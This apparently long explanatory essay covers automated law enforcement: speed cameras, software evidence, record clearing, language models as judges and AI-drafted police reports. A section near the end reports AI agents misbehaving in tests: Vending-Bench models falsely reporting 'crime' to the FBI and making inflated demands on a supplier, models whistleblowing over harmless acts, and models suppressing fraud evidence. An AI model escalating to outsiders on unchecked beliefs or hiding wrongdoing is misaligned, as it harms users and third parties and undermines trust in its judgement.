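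The main objection to dropping the presumption that computers work correctly is that trials could slow down if every device had to be proved reliable, as the ministry warns. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that computer evidence now appears in everything from complex fraud to high-volume driving cases. A defendant with nothing to lose might, for example, challenge the clock on every phone in the case. Thimbleby criticises the presumption in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* but accepts that it speeds up litigation.

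Much of that cost seems avoidable. The ministry has proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and leaving out material that a device only records, such as text messages. Some evidence will be hard to classify, but Horizon's balances clearly belong in the first category. Proof can also cover a whole system at once. English law already requires the government to approve each type of speed camera before courts accept its readings, so nobody has to re-test the design for every speeding driver. A similar approach to accounting software would still need a way to raise faults found after approval and to check whether they affected the branch in question.

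The government has moved slowly. It called for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February 2026 and supported a redrafted one in March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, by then had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, meant to change the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislating. He welcomed her engagement, but objected that changing the rules would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. Baroness Kidron, another supporter, asked how a defendant would prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

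In September 2026 the official page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed the consultation as closed, without an outcome. The page attributed the document to the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the decision now belongs to that government's successor.

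## Does software enforce rules more harshly than people do?

A driver who passes a speed camera at 31 miles an hour in a 30 zone has broken the law. Even if the camera measures the speed correctly and the fine goes to the right person, most people would call the fine harsh, because a police officer would probably have let the driver go. Software can therefore punish many more people than the police used to without making any mistakes.

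How often this happens depends on how the law is turned into code and on the penalty for each offence. Legislators set most of those penalties when catching an offender took a police officer's time.

### What an officer adds to a speed limit

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people may not do. A *standard*, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves an officer or a court to decide afterwards whether the driver met it. A rule is easier to obey and to check, but a speed limit of 30 forbids some harmless driving, such as 31 on an empty road at dawn, and allows some dangerous driving, such as 29 past a school in fog. A standard covers the right cases in principle, but drivers cannot be sure what it requires, and two courts may disagree about the same journey. Conventional software can apply only a rule, because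 a programmer has to write down the test in advance. Language models can at least attempt to apply a standard.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a rule can be applied from its words alone. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) describes two camps. Followers of H. L. A. Hart hold that the text is at least sometimes enough to decide whether a rule covers a case, while followers of Lon Fuller think nobody can understand a rule without considering its purpose. The title refers to a stock example, a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, the sign keeps out an ambulance coming for an injured walker, though the rule's purpose probably doesn't require that. A park keeper can let the ambulance in without resolving the philosophers' disagreement.

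Police officers use discretion when they enforce speed limits. According to Philosophy Talk's *Letter of the Law, Spirit of the Law*, everyone knows that a limit of 65 on an American road really means 70, and driving slower than the surrounding traffic can be unsafe. An officer who stops a car can give a warning instead of a ticket, or can see that the passenger needs a hospital, whereas a camera records the same speed regardless of the circumstances. Circumstances can also matter in court, since many American courts accept *necessity*, a defence for someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm.

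Considering a law's purpose doesn't always make people more lenient. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) found that people also blame someone who violates the spirit of a law without technically breaking it. Where the speed limit is 30, an officer who ignores a driver doing 31 at dawn might well stop one doing 29 in fog.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

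Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much judgement people still have to use when they turn a speed limit into code. They presented the experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at a Stanford conference in April 2013. Hartzog taught law in Alabama, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy.

Four academics took the speed of a Toyota Prius from its on-board computer during a commute of about an hour, and compiled a second file of speed limits. They gave both files to 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each student had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

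The students worked in three groups with different instructions. The first was to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. The professors went through it aloud with one group.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that students' ticketing programs, given the same speeds and limits, issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) says a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour. The route never had more than two police cars on it, and often had none. Students in the letter-of-the-law group were particularly likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

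Two choices explain most of a gap this large: how far over the limit a driver may go, and how long one offence lasts. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver spends five minutes at 33 in a 30 zone. A program with a tolerance of 5 miles an hour issues no ticket. A program that counts each continuous stretch of speeding as one offence issues one. A program that counts each reading separately issues

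5 × 60 = 300 tickets.

If the driver instead slows to 29 for a moment every 15 seconds, the program that counts each stretch of speeding finds about 20 offences, so a slightly slower drive results in 20 times as many tickets. The speed limit sign doesn't specify how to count offences. Officers never needed it to, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket.

Even with the cruise control set exactly at the speed limit, hills pushed the test car over it. A program without any tolerance would therefore punish drivers for something they cannot fully control.

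The experiment is poor evidence of how harsh real systems are, because the students had no legal training and a real traffic department would presumably notice if a commuter received 500 tickets in one morning. But it does show that programmers can end up making decisions that legislators never made, even when the law is a single number. The researchers concluded that a precise specification and rigorous testing would limit the variation. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they also wanted a body to set standards for such systems and code that anyone could inspect. When asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one of the students refused, and she would agree only if she could secretly exempt herself in the code.

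### The case for inefficient enforcement

Hartzog and his colleagues went on to argue that some of the cost and slowness of ordinary policing is worth keeping. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, which roughly mean detecting an offence, deciding guilt and carrying out the penalty. All three used to need people, who are expensive, so the police concentrated on the offences that mattered most. Legislators could pass a strict law knowing that only a fraction of breaches would be punished. If software makes every stage nearly free, the same law could punish far more of them.

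Suppose that a commuter speeds on 500 trips a year, and that the police catch her once and fine her $200. Speeding costs her

$200 ÷ 500 = $0.40 a trip.

If a camera catches a driver every time she goes slightly over the speed limit and the fine stays the same, she could owe $100,000 a year. Probably no legislator thought that was the right penalty for a year of driving slightly too fast.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement, or a deliberate limit, in another. Their example is Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who approved every ticket from the city's red-light cameras. He spent hours each day reviewing about 40 possible violations and rejected about 20% of them, or about eight drivers a day. Iowa City went further and banned camera tickets unless an officer witnessed the offence at the scene and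 issued the ticket in person.

Drivers in Modesto, though, owe their protection to Silva's judgement, not to the hours it takes. Slowness alone would spare drivers at random, so someone going to hospital would be no more likely to be spared than someone racing a friend. Slowness can also hurt the accused when a fast system makes the accusations and a slow one handles the objections, as the article acknowledges in a footnote.

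The article also defends countermeasures that make surveillance less efficient, such as masks and number-plate covers. This defence is less convincing, because a cover hides a hit-and-run driver's plate just as well.

It also argues that society sometimes needs people to break the law, and cites Martin Luther King and Gandhi. But both broke laws openly and expected arrest, so perfect detection would hardly have stopped them. The argument works better against technology that makes breaking the law impossible, and Hartzog said at the conference that perfect prevention was more of a problem than perfect enforcement.

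### Could the penalties change instead?

The obvious remedy is to lower the penalties. *Speed Limit* (2023) observes that authorities usually impose heavy penalties to deter offenders when they can't supervise people closely. If so, a lighter penalty should be enough when supervision is close. A fine of 40 cents a trip would leave the commuter paying what she paid before.

There is some evidence that smaller, more reliable fines would work. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and re-offending fell by 70%. Higher fines added little. People seem to change their behaviour mostly because they discover they can get caught, and a small fine can be enough for that.

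Some places have built leniency into how they enforce speed limits. New York City's speed cameras ticket only drivers going at least 11 miles an hour over the limit, and the ticket costs $50 and adds no points to the driver's licence. An officer who stops the same car can issue a ticket that costs more and does add points, so here the software is more lenient than the person. Police guidance in England generally allows drivers 10% plus 2 miles an hour over the limit before any penalty, which means 35 in a 30 zone. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, documents a similar, deliberate gap between a clear rule and the version the technology enforces.

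These examples weaken the claim that automation leads to perfect enforcement, but they don't refute it. Somebody has to choose the tolerance and lower the fine, and the people who can do that may prefer the money. Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013. Automated systems are also hard to change once a city depends on them, so cities should set the penalty before they install the cameras.

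### Who benefits from discretion

Police officers do not show the same leniency to everyone. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at 10 miles an hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often write down 9 for a driver who was going faster. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found in a 2021 study that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount. An officer who stops a driver can also question, search or arrest them, which a camera can't do. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, quoted by Hartzog and colleagues, points out that police often use a traffic violation as an excuse to look for evidence of something else.

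The most direct comparison comes from Chicago, where Wenfei Xu and colleagues in 2024 estimated the racial makeup of drivers on each street and compared it with camera tickets and police stops. On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of camera tickets but about 70% of police stops.

Cameras can still burden some groups more than others, because officials decide where to put them and engineers decide how wide roads are, and wider roads encourage speeding. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. A flat fine also hurts a poor household more than a rich one. Cameras reduce police stops only if police departments also decide to make fewer of them. I doubt many have done so unprompted, but there is much less evidence on that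 than on bias in the stops themselves.

Hartzog and colleagues accept that removing discretion can have advantages "in certain areas or in certain ways". The Chicago figures seem a good reason to go further and remove officers' discretion over routine speeding. That discretion is most valuable in unusual cases, such as a medical emergency, and a city can hear those cases after the ticket is issued without having officers choose which cars to stop.

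Lenient enforcement also harms people. A 2010 Cochrane Collaboration review of 35 speed camera studies found that crashes near the cameras fell by 8% to 49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers thought the studies were only of moderate quality. Authorities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, so crashes would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But all 28 studies that counted crashes found a reduction, which would be unlikely if cameras had no effect.

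### A speed limit that had already changed

Drivers can accept strict enforcement more easily if the cameras are accurate. On 15 December 2025, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, announced that some of its cameras had been wrong for years. The company's *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 false activations since 2021.

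The cameras enforce variable speed limits, which appear on electronic signs and change with the traffic. They measured speed correctly but sometimes applied an old limit. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a driver who speeds up to 50 when the sign changes from 40 to 50, and is recorded as speeding because the camera is still enforcing 40. Winn Solicitors' *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025) puts the delay between sign and camera at ten seconds and the number of affected cameras at 154 out of 400. A software update apparently caused the delay, according to *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined* (Toth, 2025). The same fault occurred with Alameda County's recalled warrants, where a computer went on using an order after an authority had changed it.

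The cameras recorded more than six million activations over the same period, as Carwow's *Speed camera glitch* (2025) notes. The known error rate is therefore

2,650 ÷ 6,000,000 ≈ 0.04%,

or about 1 in 2,300. That is very low, and it helps to explain how the fault lasted so long. But the errors all fell in the few seconds after a limit changed, so, as with Horizon, a good overall record says little about the disputed case. The driver also had no good way to prove the mistake. A speeding notice in England can arrive up to two weeks after the offence, and few people will remember exactly what a sign showed as they passed.

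One driver challenged an alleged offence on the M5. Highways Magazine reports that the challenge led National Highways to tell the Department for Transport about the fault on 10 September 2025, and that ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national. The review has since grown to cover cases back to 2019, according to Vibe 107.6's *Thousands more speeding cases could be overturned due to faulty cameras*.

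Police dropped about 14 cases for every known false activation. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* reports more than 36,000 dropped cases across 22 police force areas. Irwin Mitchell describes these as cancelled places on speed awareness courses, short classes that many drivers can take instead of a fine and points. Many of those drivers were presumably speeding, so a small fault also let off many real offenders.

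Baltimore's cameras were much worse. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that one had ticketed a car standing still at a red light. A consultant's audit, which the city withheld until the newspaper obtained it in 2014, estimated that more than 10% of the tickets were wrong. With about 700,000 tickets a year at $40 each, a 10% error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines.

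### How three points become a lost licence

A wrong $40 fine is irritating but ends when the driver pays, whereas points on a licence accumulate. In England, a speeding ticket normally costs £100 and adds three points. A driver who collects 12 points within three years usually faces a ban of at least six months, and someone who passed the test less than two years ago loses the licence at six points.

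Consider a delivery driver with nine points, all deserved, who passes a sign on the M5 just as the limit goes up. The false ticket brings the total to

9 + 3 = 12,

and the driver is facing a ban and probably the loss of a job. The court can make an exception for severe hardship, but if the driver has already accepted the ticket, it normally treats the last three points as settled. Driving during the ban would be a crime in itself, with a possible prison sentence. This is escalation in its simplest form, because each step is only an addition. (Under a program that issued a ticket for every reading, one reading a second, a driver with a clean licence would reach 12 points in four seconds.)

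In the Australian state of Queensland, the addition itself was wrong. A driver there gets four points for not wearing a seatbelt, and double points for a second offence within a year. Two offences therefore come to

4 + (2 × 4) = 12,

which is exactly the number at which a driver with a full licence must accept either a suspension or a year on probation. Without the doubling, the total is eight and nothing further happens. In 2023 the state's transport department admitted that it had wrongly given double points to more than 1,800 drivers for seatbelt offences, and several hundred of them had faced suspension or another licence penalty as a result.

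A driver could lose their licence in error even if the seatbelt photographs were accurate, because the department's system made the mistake later, when it calculated the points. Someone checking each image for a seatbelt would have approved it without finding the mistake. To notice it, a driver would have had to know the doubling rule better than the department did.

### When a literal rule helps

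Software's strictness can also work in people's favour. Many American states let people seal or erase an old criminal record after some years without another conviction, but traditionally they had to apply, which can mean forms, fees, fingerprints and a court hearing. A 2020 study of Michigan's system by the law professors J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of those eligible had cleared a record within five years of qualifying. The inefficient process protected nobody and left the rest with records that the law would have let them clear.

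In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first law for clearing criminal records automatically. Software searches court records for cases that qualify, such as charges that ended without a conviction, and seals them without anyone having to apply. It sealed more than 30 million records in its first year, far more than clerks could have sealed by hand. Michigan, whose unemployment computer system had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, began clearing records automatically in 2023.

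But missing dispositions are a problem here too. If a charge was dismissed and the dismissal was never recorded, the program will skip it, and the person most clearly entitled to a clean record will have to go back to the courthouse to ask for one.

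## Does AI that can read text judge context better?

The police message that doomed Walter Child named his victim as Robert Louis Stevenson. A current language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, would presumably recognise the novelist and ask whether the case was about a book. The same ability should help with real records. A program that only compares codes may treat a dismissed charge like a conviction, but a language model can read the word "dismissed" and has processed enough legal text to respond to its meaning.

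The ability to read text helps most when a record is true but somebody has misread it. It helps much less when the record is false, as with Timia Chaplin's warrant in North Carolina, because the wording probably didn't reveal the error. Even when a record is true, being able to read it isn't always enough. The staff who checked foreign students against the FBI's database could read the word "dismissed", but the students still lost their immigration records.

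### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment used four versions of the appeal, varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with *precedent*, the earlier rulings that courts are expected to follow.

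GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were not affected by how likeable the defendant was. The judges were influenced by sympathy and followed precedent less closely. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran call the model a *formalist*, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. When they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

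The human side of the comparison is small. If the 31 judges were spread evenly, each version had about

31 ÷ 4 ≈ 8 judges,

so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on them. It also tested only one model. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, attributes the formalism to the model's architecture, which is more than a few failed prompts can establish. Where Claude's draft recommended AI for cases in which emotion might cloud a judge's thinking, the two men inserted a note that they doubted there were many.

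University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a later experiment. Judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

### Newer models and real cases

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by what was just ignored the law, while people weighed the two against each other. Asking the models to consider sympathy made their decisions slightly less rigid, contrary to what Posner and Saran had found, but still far more rigid than people's.

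The newest models look better on real cases. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote up three judgments for each case: the court's actual one, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and a loose one that relied on grounds the evidence did not support. The researchers ran seven models on 128 of the cases and recorded which judgment each model's outcome most resembled.

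GPT-5.6 came closest to the real court's outcome 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 84% of the time. The published percentages imply that the four commercial models missed 53 times in 512 attempts, and that 39 of those misses were too rigid. The three models that anyone can download missed between a third and two-thirds of the time, mostly by being too loose. So GPT-4o's commercial successors show its formalism mainly in the cases they get wrong. GPT-5.6 still named the wrong charge in about one case in nine, which would be a serious error rate for a court.

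These files were also unusually complete. They included the background of the case, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, none of which Child's judge had. When Tu and colleagues replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the average score of a system built on one of the downloadable models fell by 24 points. Turning an event into text can evidently lose a great deal of information, even if the software reads the text well.

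Some irrelevant details also influence models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models and found that one good trait affected their overall view of a person less than it affects people's. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, meaning they tended to rate people as more moral because someone had wronged them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with assigned political views, and found that an emotional statement from the defendant could backfire and that the assigned views strongly affected how severe the verdicts were.

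### Is a strict judge a bad judge?

In his lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. He argued that experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when the rules produce injustice. According to a newspaper column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' behaviour may reveal either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and the two may be the same.

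The war crimes experiment gives no basis for choosing between them, because it varied how likeable the defendant was, not how fair the outcome was. Judges who are more lenient towards likeable defendants treat unlikeable ones more harshly by comparison. As with police officers' leniency towards speeding drivers, that unevenness is a fairly strong argument for strictness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, observe that judges can notice things missing from a file, such as remorse, but that tiredness and a defendant's manner also influence them.

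Katz and Zamir's results are more worrying than plain strictness would be. If one line of instructions determines whether a model follows the law or pursues justice, whoever writes that line makes a decision that a judge would otherwise make in each case. The choice of product matters just as much. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

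This makes the models' consistency somewhat less reassuring. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, published in *Justice Quarterly*, compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases and found that the models' sentences varied much less. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models judged what is "reasonable" roughly as people do, again with far less variation. But if a trial court and an appeal court both consult the same model, its second answer adds as little as the duplicate judgment against Child in Michigan.

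Strictness is probably a secondary issue when a record has been misread. In most of these experiments the model could take the facts in the file as given, and even a perfectly strict or perfectly wise judge will convict an innocent person if they believe a false record. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills judges use to establish facts. That objection seems stronger than the one about formalism, because it applies however well the model reads.

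Surveys cited in Posner's lecture suggest that most US federal judges use AI in some capacity. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* reports that Irish guidelines caution judges against relying on AI for legal analysis. It also reports that courts in Quebec have annulled an arbitration award that software appeared to have largely written.

### A vending machine reports a crime

A model that acts on its own also has to work out what is true. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a second program to fill the machine.

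In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, but they hadn't, and the attempt to restock failed. It also misread the rule that a business failed if it didn't pay the fee for ten days in a row, taking the limit to be ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives and then declared the business closed.

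The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. Because the model had already written in its messages that the business was closed, it treated the fee as theft and addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about a "cyber financial crime". When the system prompted it to continue, it replied that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It later listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". These add up to the original $500, so the $24 seems to include every fee since the first day, even those charged before the supposed closure.

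Apart from the misread rule, each step follows fairly sensibly from the one before. The escalation happens inside a single program, with the model's own earlier output serving as the false record. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its stock only once, before a delivery arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order that had cost $272.50, and gave the supplier one second to pay.

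The models failed because they did not check again. Waiting for the supplier's next email or looking at the stock again that afternoon would have been enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run, after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock. Poor reading in general does not explain the failures, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one human who tried the task.

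Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced it several times. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that Andon Labs, which created the test, has since extended it to a full simulated year. The run shows how such a mistake can grow, but not how often a current model would make it.

### When should a model call the authorities?

Later tests measured whether models report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders. In one, SnitchBench, a fictional drug company falsifies the results of a clinical trial, and the model reads four increasingly incriminating documents. dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion* reports that xAI's Grok 4 was the most likely to contact the government and the press. Under the test's instructions, which Willison reproduces, only outside contacts count, so an email to the company's own compliance office doesn't qualify.

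The evidence in SnitchBench was damning, and many people would want it reported. Results from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditing tool first run on 14 leading models, were more troubling. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri*, some models tried to expose "misconduct" that was explicitly harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to familiar story patterns. A company piping water into the ocean resembles a pollution scandal, much as a man called Child and the word "kidnapped" resemble a crime.

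Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that whistleblowing by agents based on its Opus model risks "misfiring" if users give them incomplete or misleading information. An agent connected to a police or court database would be given that kind of information.

Simply training models to keep quiet would cause a different problem. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 recent models in a scenario where the company profited from fraud and violent crime, and most suppressed the evidence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, list both assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers among the failures of current models.

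Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found a more promising approach in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). Models contacted outsiders less often when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, and more often when told to act morally. An organisation could therefore give its agent a named person to alert, who can check the original documents before anybody calls the police. The model's suspicion would then be treated as a lead to investigate, as long as the named person isn't involved in the fraud.

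### A joke in a school chat

Thousands of American school districts already use software that scans pupils' messages and documents on school accounts and sends alerts about signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported on two such programs, Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, in August 2025.

Friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her family says in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

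Her mother blamed software that picks out words regardless of context. A better language model might have recognised the joke, but only if it also had the friends' earlier remarks. A 2023 Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police at once, which left the adults little room to ask her about it first. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the message as a chance to teach her.

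In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework, but defended the system, saying it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those threats were real, many parents would accept a lot of false alarms, and an awkward talk with a counsellor after a wrong alert does little harm.

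A wrong alert is harder to defend when it ends in custody. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of these may have saved a life and others may have followed a bad joke, but the total doesn't show how many of each there were. There seems to be no independent research showing that scanning reduces suicide or violence.

### Police reports written by software

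Someone can usually check a school alert against the pupil's own words, but a police report is often the account that everyone else reads. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges and judges use it to set bail, frequently without watching the video.

Since 2024 the American company Axon has sold Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in the gaps and sign it. When police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software of this kind, it produced a report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

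The frog is as obvious an error as Statute 1566, so nobody will be prosecuted over it. Errors that read normally are more dangerous. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, announced that it would not accept police narratives written with AI. It mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene.

A model can also invent detail when it has too little to work with. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described video in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to write a report narrative. She wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their use-of-force reports did not match the footage.

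The benefits are uncertain. A Heber City sergeant said the software saved him six to eight hours a week, but a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that it did not make officers any faster at writing reports.

When a report turns out to be wrong, it matters whether the software or the officer wrote the wrong sentence. Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original draft, and one of its managers said that keeping it would create disclosure problems for customers. California has since passed a law requiring its police, from January 2026, to disclose that AI helped write a report, have the officer sign it, and keep the first draft for as long as the report. Utah also requires disclosure, and the officer must certify that the report is accurate. But most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in many cases nobody will compare the draft with the recording.

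## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Officers should correct any mistakes in a police report drafted by software before they sign it. How much this review protects people depends on how often reviewers catch wrong decisions and how often they overturn right ones.

Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions to penalise someone, and that 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors leaves

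500 × 0.6 = 300.

If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds

9,500 × 0.02 = 190

new errors, for a total of 490. After 10,000 checks, the number of wrong decisions has fallen by 10.

The review still does some good, because the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. It spares 200 innocent people and lets off 190 who deserved the penalty. Most people would probably accept that trade if the penalty were jail. But if the software were more accurate and only 1% of its decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would remove 40 errors and add 198. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same, review reduces total errors only when the software is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time.

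How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they work independently, and also on how many of them must agree before a decision changes.

| Procedure | Original errors left | Correct decisions overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can overturn | 108 | 559 | 667 |
| Three independent reviewers, two must agree | 324 | 11 | 335 |
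| Three reviewers, the last two copy the first | 300 | 190 | 490 |

If any one of three independent reviewers can overturn a decision, 500 × 0.6³ = 108 of the original errors remain. This is the best result for innocent people, but it gives the highest total. Requiring two votes to overturn a decision gives the lowest total but leaves more innocent people penalised than a single reviewer would. If the second and third reviewers rely heavily on the first, nearly 300 of the original errors remain.

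These rates are invented. Agencies rarely measure the real ones, so the evidence comes mainly from experiments and a few cases where researchers could see what reviewers did.

### Comparing faces after the machine has answered

Automation bias, or deferring to a machine's answer, shows up fairly consistently when people compare faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain the faces belonged to different people to certain they belonged to the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which one group read was a computer's earlier decision and another group read was a human's. For every pair, half of the volunteers in each of these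 two groups saw "same person" and half saw "different people".

The label moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain" that a stranger is the suspect. Volunteers who saw a label could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, but the label changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore achieve little, since these volunteers seem to have been looking carefully already.

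The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted humans less to identify faces. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general deference to any earlier decision. If so, an officer who receives a name from another police force faces much the same problem as one who receives it from software.

Time pressure makes people rely on the machine more. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, which meant six errors across the 78 pairs.

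The system's help improved accuracy at every speed, and most of all at two seconds. But when the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate than they had been alone. Some of them had evidently given the right answer a few seconds earlier and abandoned it. On average, people with the system's help also did worse than the system by itself, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers too. (An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant.)

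These were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, and a detective with a week to investigate should do better. But police comparisons are harder in other ways. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment by White and colleagues in which people looked for a face among eight candidates chosen by an algorithm, as police do with a candidate list, and got less than 70% right. Poor images probably make people defer more to the algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the faces, and a blurred still from a security camera hides at least as much.

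### The call screeners who overruled a faulty score

Human reviewers do not always defer to the machine. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the call screeners at its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each family from 1 to 20. The score estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the family. The screeners decided whether to send an investigator, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in the highest-scoring cases, which were labelled "mandatory".

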